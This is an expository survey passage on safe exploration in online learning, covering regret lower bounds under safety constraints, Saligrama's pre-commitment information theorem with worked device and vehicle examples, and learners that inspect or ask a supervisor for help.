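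Their simplest example is a linear constraint with a limit of zero, where the only action known to be safe is the origin and measuring there gives no information. Any other action would be unsafe if the unknown constraint vector pointed in the same direction. In two dimensions, half of all actions are safe, and the best of them may earn 1 per round while the origin earns nothing. A few small steps would show which half is safe, but each might be a violation, so the learner must stay at the origin and can fall 10,000 behind after 10,000 rounds.

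The usual measures don't capture this problem's difficulty, since the eluder dimension is small and good methods exist both for predicting the constraint and for minimising the losses. Sridharan and Yoo therefore add a result in the other direction. Suppose no way of converting desired actions into provably safe ones keeps the average loss near zero, after allowing for the remaining uncertainty. Then a set like $P^*$ exists and no safe algorithm has sublinear regret. The proof uses a fixed loss function under which every unsafe action has the same loss as the best safe one. The result is asymptotic because learning the exact values in $P^*$ takes unlimited data, so it doesn't establish how soon the loss becomes noticeable.

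The most common case is a list of unrelated options. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) point out in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* that using the known safe option reveals nothing about the cost of the others. If each option used must be safe with high probability, the problem has no solution. It becomes solvable if the limit applies only to the expected cost of a random choice, as in the episodes that Stradi and colleagues study.

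### A thin safety gap

When the safe set can grow, the learner may still need a great deal of data. Pacchiano and colleagues study a learner whose actions have a reward between 0 and 1 and a cost that must not exceed a limit. The known safe action has reward $r_0$, and its cost is below the limit by the safety gap $g$. For actions with $d$ features, they prove that every algorithm has, on some problem, a regret of at least

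$$\max\left\{ \frac{d\sqrt{T}}{8e^2},\ \frac{1-r_0}{21\,g^2} \right\}.$$

The first term applies even without a safety requirement. When the second term is larger, the result requires a horizon of at least about $21.7/g^2$ rounds.

The inverse square comes from a pair of problems that are hard to tell apart. Take $r_0 = 0.5$. A second option earns 1, but its cost is $2g$ above the limit. The limit applies to expected cost, so the learner can use this option a third of the time and the known one otherwise, earning 0.667 on average. A third option earns 0.714, and its cost is either $g$ below the limit or $2g$ above it. If the cost is below the limit, the learner should always use this option. If the cost is above, each use replaces a use of the option that earns 1, losing 0.286. The two possible costs differ by only $3g$, and each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the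 learner needs on the order of $1/g^2$ trials to tell which problem it faces.

With $r_0 = 0.5$, a gap of 0.01 gives a minimum regret of 238, provided the horizon is at least about 217,000 rounds. A gap of 0.001 gives a minimum of 23,810, provided the horizon is at least 21.7 million rounds. At the shortest horizon, both amount to a small loss of about 0.001 per round.

For a fixed gap, the second term doesn't grow with $T$. It grows linearly only across problems whose gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. In the two cases above, the horizon is 100 times as long and the minimum regret is 100 times as large. So no algorithm can guarantee a sublinear bound that holds for every gap, however small.

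Pacchiano and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order $(1 + (1-r_0)/g)\,d\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and leave open whether the lower bound's dependence on $g^2$ is the best possible. At a horizon of order $1/g^2$, both bounds are of order $1/g^2$ for a fixed number of features. The regret from searching that Zuo and Stradi later derived for episodes also scales as $1/g^2$ when no policy has a larger margin than the reference.

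### Evidence that arrives too late

Even informative safe trials may not be enough if each one uses up part of the margin that keeps the learner safe. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, studies how much a learner can find out before it has to rely on what it has learned to stay safe.

Suppose two models of the environment are both plausible at the start. Under the *target* model, a bold policy is safe and valuable. Under the *alternative*, the same policy eventually breaks the safety limit. *Commitment* is the first action after which the learner could no longer be sure of staying safe if the alternative were true. Until then it can always retreat. The learner chooses the committing action before seeing its result, so the result can't help justify the choice.

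The *pre-commitment information* $I$ measures the evidence that is available in time. It is the largest value, over all safe rules, of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\left[ \ln \frac{P_{\text{target}}(\text{record})}{P_{\text{alternative}}(\text{record})} \right],$$

where the record ends with the committing action and leaves out its result. The unit is the *nat*. Evidence of 2 nats favours the target by odds of about 7 to 1, and each further nat multiplies the odds by 2.7.

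Let $\eta$ be the permitted probability of any violation during the whole run. If commitment leads to a violation under the alternative, the learner may commit with probability at most $\eta$ when the alternative is true. When the records under the two models look alike, the learner must also behave alike under both. A standard inequality makes this precise:

$$P_{\text{target}}(\text{no commitment}) \ \ge\ \tfrac12 e^{-I} - \eta.$$

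Let $G$ be the part of the target's value that the learner can reach only by committing. Then the regret under the target satisfies

$$R_T \ \ge\ G\left(\tfrac12 e^{-I} - \eta\right) - \zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is a correction for runs in which a violation occurs. If $I$ stays bounded while $G$ grows in proportion to $T$, and $\eta$ and $\zeta/T$ tend to zero, the regret is linear. The theorem makes no assumption about the algorithm beyond safety, so better estimation or planning can't get round it.

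### A device that may be worn

Saligrama illustrates the theorem with a device that heats up. In each round the operator chooses a command $u_t$ between 0 and 1 and earns $u_t$. The device has a limited thermal headroom $H_t$, which must not fall below zero:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t - \theta u_t^2.$$

A healthy device has wear $\theta = 0$ and never loses headroom, while a worn one has $\theta = 1$. After each command the operator gets a reading $\theta u_t + \text{noise}$. Suppose the noise has variance 1, the headroom starts at 4, and the horizon is 10,000 rounds.

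An oracle that knows the device is healthy uses full power throughout and earns 10,000. An operator who must allow for wear has to keep the sum of the squared commands at or below 4, and can earn at most 200, by using a command of 0.02 in every round. This rule is optimal in the worst case, because nobody can safely earn more from a worn device, but it earns 9,800 less than the oracle when the device is healthy.

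A reading at command $u$ gives $u^2/2$ nats, so four rounds at full power give 2 nats, and they use all the headroom. Smaller commands don't yield more information from the same headroom, because heat and information both scale with the square of the command. At a command of 0.02, all 10,000 rounds together also give 2 nats.

Saligrama sets the permitted failure probability at $1/T^2$, which is one in 100 million here. To commit reliably on a healthy device while staying within that limit on a worn one, the operator needs about $2\ln T$, or 18.4 nats, of evidence. The readings support odds of about 7 to 1, but the safety limit requires about 100 million to 1. The formula gives a regret of at least $9{,}800 \times \tfrac12 e^{-2}$, or about 660. The correction term is 0.0001.

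The formula simplifies Saligrama's theorem and gives a much looser bound. The exact version gives the highest probability of commitment compatible with 2 nats and the permitted failure probability. The table shows the results for this device. A healthy device can't overheat, so these figures need no correction.

| Permitted failure probability | Evidence needed (nats) | Highest chance of committing on a healthy device | Minimum regret |
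|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 82% | 1,750 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 28% | 7,040 |
| 0.000001% | 18.4 | 13% | 8,530 |

Much of the loss therefore comes from the very strict failure probability. But even at 5%, regret grows linearly with the horizon, because doubling it roughly doubles $G$ and leaves the 2 nats unchanged.

If the wear could be anything from 0 to 1, the minimum regret is higher still, at about 9,280 for the strictest failure probability. Heating is less of a danger in a device with wear 0.2, so the operator can earn up to 447 without committing, but the device is also much harder to distinguish from a healthy one. The readings give at most 0.4 nats of information.

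The loss is linear only because a healthy device has no thermal limit. Suppose the device's true wear is 0.25 and the alternative is still 1. The oracle then earns 400 and the cautious rule 200, and both amounts grow like $\sqrt{T}$. The exact bound on regret is about 185, again at the strictest failure probability. This regret is sublinear, but the operator still misses nearly all of the extra 200 that knowing the wear would have earned. Saligrama therefore suggests comparing the regret with the oracle's advantage as well as with $T$.

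The same obstacle arises in problems that don't involve heat. Saligrama proves linear regret for a controller that has to hold a system near its target using an input that might consume a hidden security margin. The controller observes the system's state perfectly but not the margin, and its readings can reveal a connection between the input and the margin only when it uses the input. Even a connection whose strength shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ can block almost all of the achievable gain.

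The theorem depends on a strict limit on the probability of a violation. A requirement that limits only the total violation may let the learner commit often under the alternative, and the argument then fails. This is consistent with the much better results researchers obtain for total violation.

### Changing what the learner can observe

A different sensor can provide evidence that no estimator could extract from the original readings. The original sensor recorded heating only while it happened, so it provided no further evidence once the operator stopped using headroom. Suppose the operator can instead read the remaining headroom directly, again with noise of variance 1. Two rounds at full power use 2 units of headroom if the device is worn and none if it is healthy. That difference remains after the operator sets the command to zero, so each further reading adds 2 nats, and about ten readings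 supply enough evidence for the strictest failure probability in the table. The regret falls from thousands to around ten.

Headroom that refills has a similar effect. If the device recovers 0.01 units per round, the operator can keep testing, and the evidence grows by 0.005 nats per round on top of the initial 2. It reaches the required 18.4 nats after about 3,300 rounds, a third of the horizon. For a horizon of a million rounds, the requirement rises to 27.6 nats, but reaching it takes only about 5,100 rounds, or 0.5% of the horizon. With any steady rate of recovery, the share of the horizon spent on testing tends to zero as the horizon grows.

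Sometimes the learner can rule out only some of the alternatives. Saligrama simulated a system of eight components, one of which is drifting towards failure. The controller has 36 safe rounds to find it and can inspect one component per round. After that it must protect every component it hasn't ruled out, and with $k$ candidates left it earns $1/k$ per round. It may wrongly clear the faulty component with probability at most one in a million.

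Over 1,000 rounds, a controller that always protected all eight components earned 0.157 per round, and an oracle earned 1. The learner earned 0.389 and had an average of 3.6 candidates left for the faulty component. It identified that component exactly in only 10.6% of runs, but shortening the list recovered about 28% of the difference between the cautious controller and the oracle. If the number of safe inspections stays fixed, the cumulative shortfall from the remaining difference still grows linearly with the number of rounds.

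### Safe experiments that can be repeated

Sublinear regret is possible when a cautious action is informative and the learner can repeat it without using anything up. Saligrama proves this for a single unknown number $\theta$. The learner runs an experiment designed for some value $\vartheta$. If $\vartheta$ is at most $\theta$, the experiment is safe and returns the system to a state from which the next experiment can start. Each experiment gives a noisy measurement of $\theta$. The shortfall from designing for $\vartheta$ instead of $\theta$ is at most $\omega(\theta - \vartheta)$, where $\omega$ is nondecreasing and $\omega(0) = 0$.

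The learner always designs for the lower end of a confidence interval. Let $b_t$ be the confidence radius after $t$ experiments. As long as the intervals hold, $\vartheta$ is never above $\theta$, so every experiment is safe, and it is never more than two radii below. With intervals that all hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ and a largest possible reward of $r_{\max}$, the expected regret is at most

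$$r_{\max} + \sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\omega(2b_{t-1})\bigr] + r_{\max}(T-1)\,\delta.$$

The first term covers the first experiment, before there are any data. The last covers the chance that an interval fails, and setting $\delta = 1/T^2$ makes it negligible. If every experiment is about equally informative, the radius shrinks like $\sqrt{\log T/t}$. The regret is then of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ if the loss is proportional to the error, and $(\log T)^2$ if the loss grows with the square of the error. If the accumulated information grows only like $\sqrt{t}$, a loss proportional to the error gives regret of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithms.

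Saligrama's example is a vehicle that repeatedly drives towards a wall from a distance of 1 and brakes as hard as it can. Its reward is its speed $v$ when it starts braking. With braking strength $\theta$ it stops within distance $v^2/(2\theta)$, so the highest safe speed is $\sqrt{2\theta}$. The only known fact about $\theta$ is that it lies between 0.5 and 1.5, but each hard stop that keeps the vehicle safe also gives the controller a measurement of $\theta$ with a standard deviation of 0.3.

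If $\theta$ is actually 1, the best speed is 1.41. A controller that always allows for the weakest brakes drives at 1.00 and loses about 2,070 over 5,000 runs. The learning controller also starts at 1.00. When its estimate is accurate, the formula for the radius gives a speed of about 1.27 after 100 runs and 1.37 after 1,000, and its total loss over 5,000 runs is roughly 190. In 20,000 simulated sequences of 5,000 runs, the learning controller never hit the wall.

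The lower confidence bound is essential. A controller that relied on the plain estimate would drive too fast about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. More data would reduce the excess speed but not how often it occurs. After one safe measurement, ten runs at the estimated speed have an 82% chance of hitting the wall at least once.

The worn device has no such experiment, because each informative command permanently uses up headroom. Even when information keeps growing, the learner may not have a safe way to move from testing to the better policy, and ruling out different alternatives may take different tests that no single safe policy can combine. The recovery theorem avoids these problems by assuming that the system resets and that the learner knows which direction is cautious.

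### Inspection and help from outside

All these limits assume that the learner gets information only by acting. Suppose the operator can take the device out of service for a round while a technician measures the wear, with noise of variance 1. Each inspection gives half a nat of information and uses no headroom, so about 37 inspections supply the 18.4 nats. Each one forgoes a reward of 1, so a healthy device loses about 37 in total, compared with at least 8,530 without inspection. The number of inspections grows only like $4\ln T$.

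This result depends on which losses are counted. If each visit also counts as a loss of 50 rounds of full power, the total rises to about 1,890, which is still much less than the loss without inspection. But if a healthy device can become worn at any time, an inspection soon goes out of date. The operator then has to keep inspecting, and at a constant rate of inspection the total loss grows linearly again.

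Inspection is most useful when a single mistake could be disastrous. Ordinary regret bounds are proportional to the range of possible losses, so they are too loose to be of much use if one outcome is a million times as bad as losing a round's reward. If an inspection would reveal the danger beforehand, the learner gives up only that reward by inspecting, which reduces expected loss whenever the chance of disaster is above one in a million. To use this rule, the learner needs a cautious estimate of the danger before each decision. It will skip inspections it needed if the estimate is too low, and inspect in almost every round and earn almost nothing if the estimate is far too high.

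Plaut, Zhu and Russell study how a learner can avoid irreparable harm in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). They observe that most online learning algorithms in effect try every behaviour and see what works, which makes sense only if no single mistake is too harmful. The standard model makes this assumption by treating actions as having no permanent effect on the environment. They instead give the learner a designated supervisor it can ask for help, and they consider such a supervisor critical for AI systems in high-stakes uses.

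Asking for help may not reduce the learner's reward, so ordinary regret can fail to count it. A learner that asks in every round and follows good advice could have zero regret while the supervisor does all the work. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit both the regret and the number of requests, and both should grow more slowly than the horizon. For the hospital studied by Baharav and colleagues, regret counts only help, in the form of excess tests.
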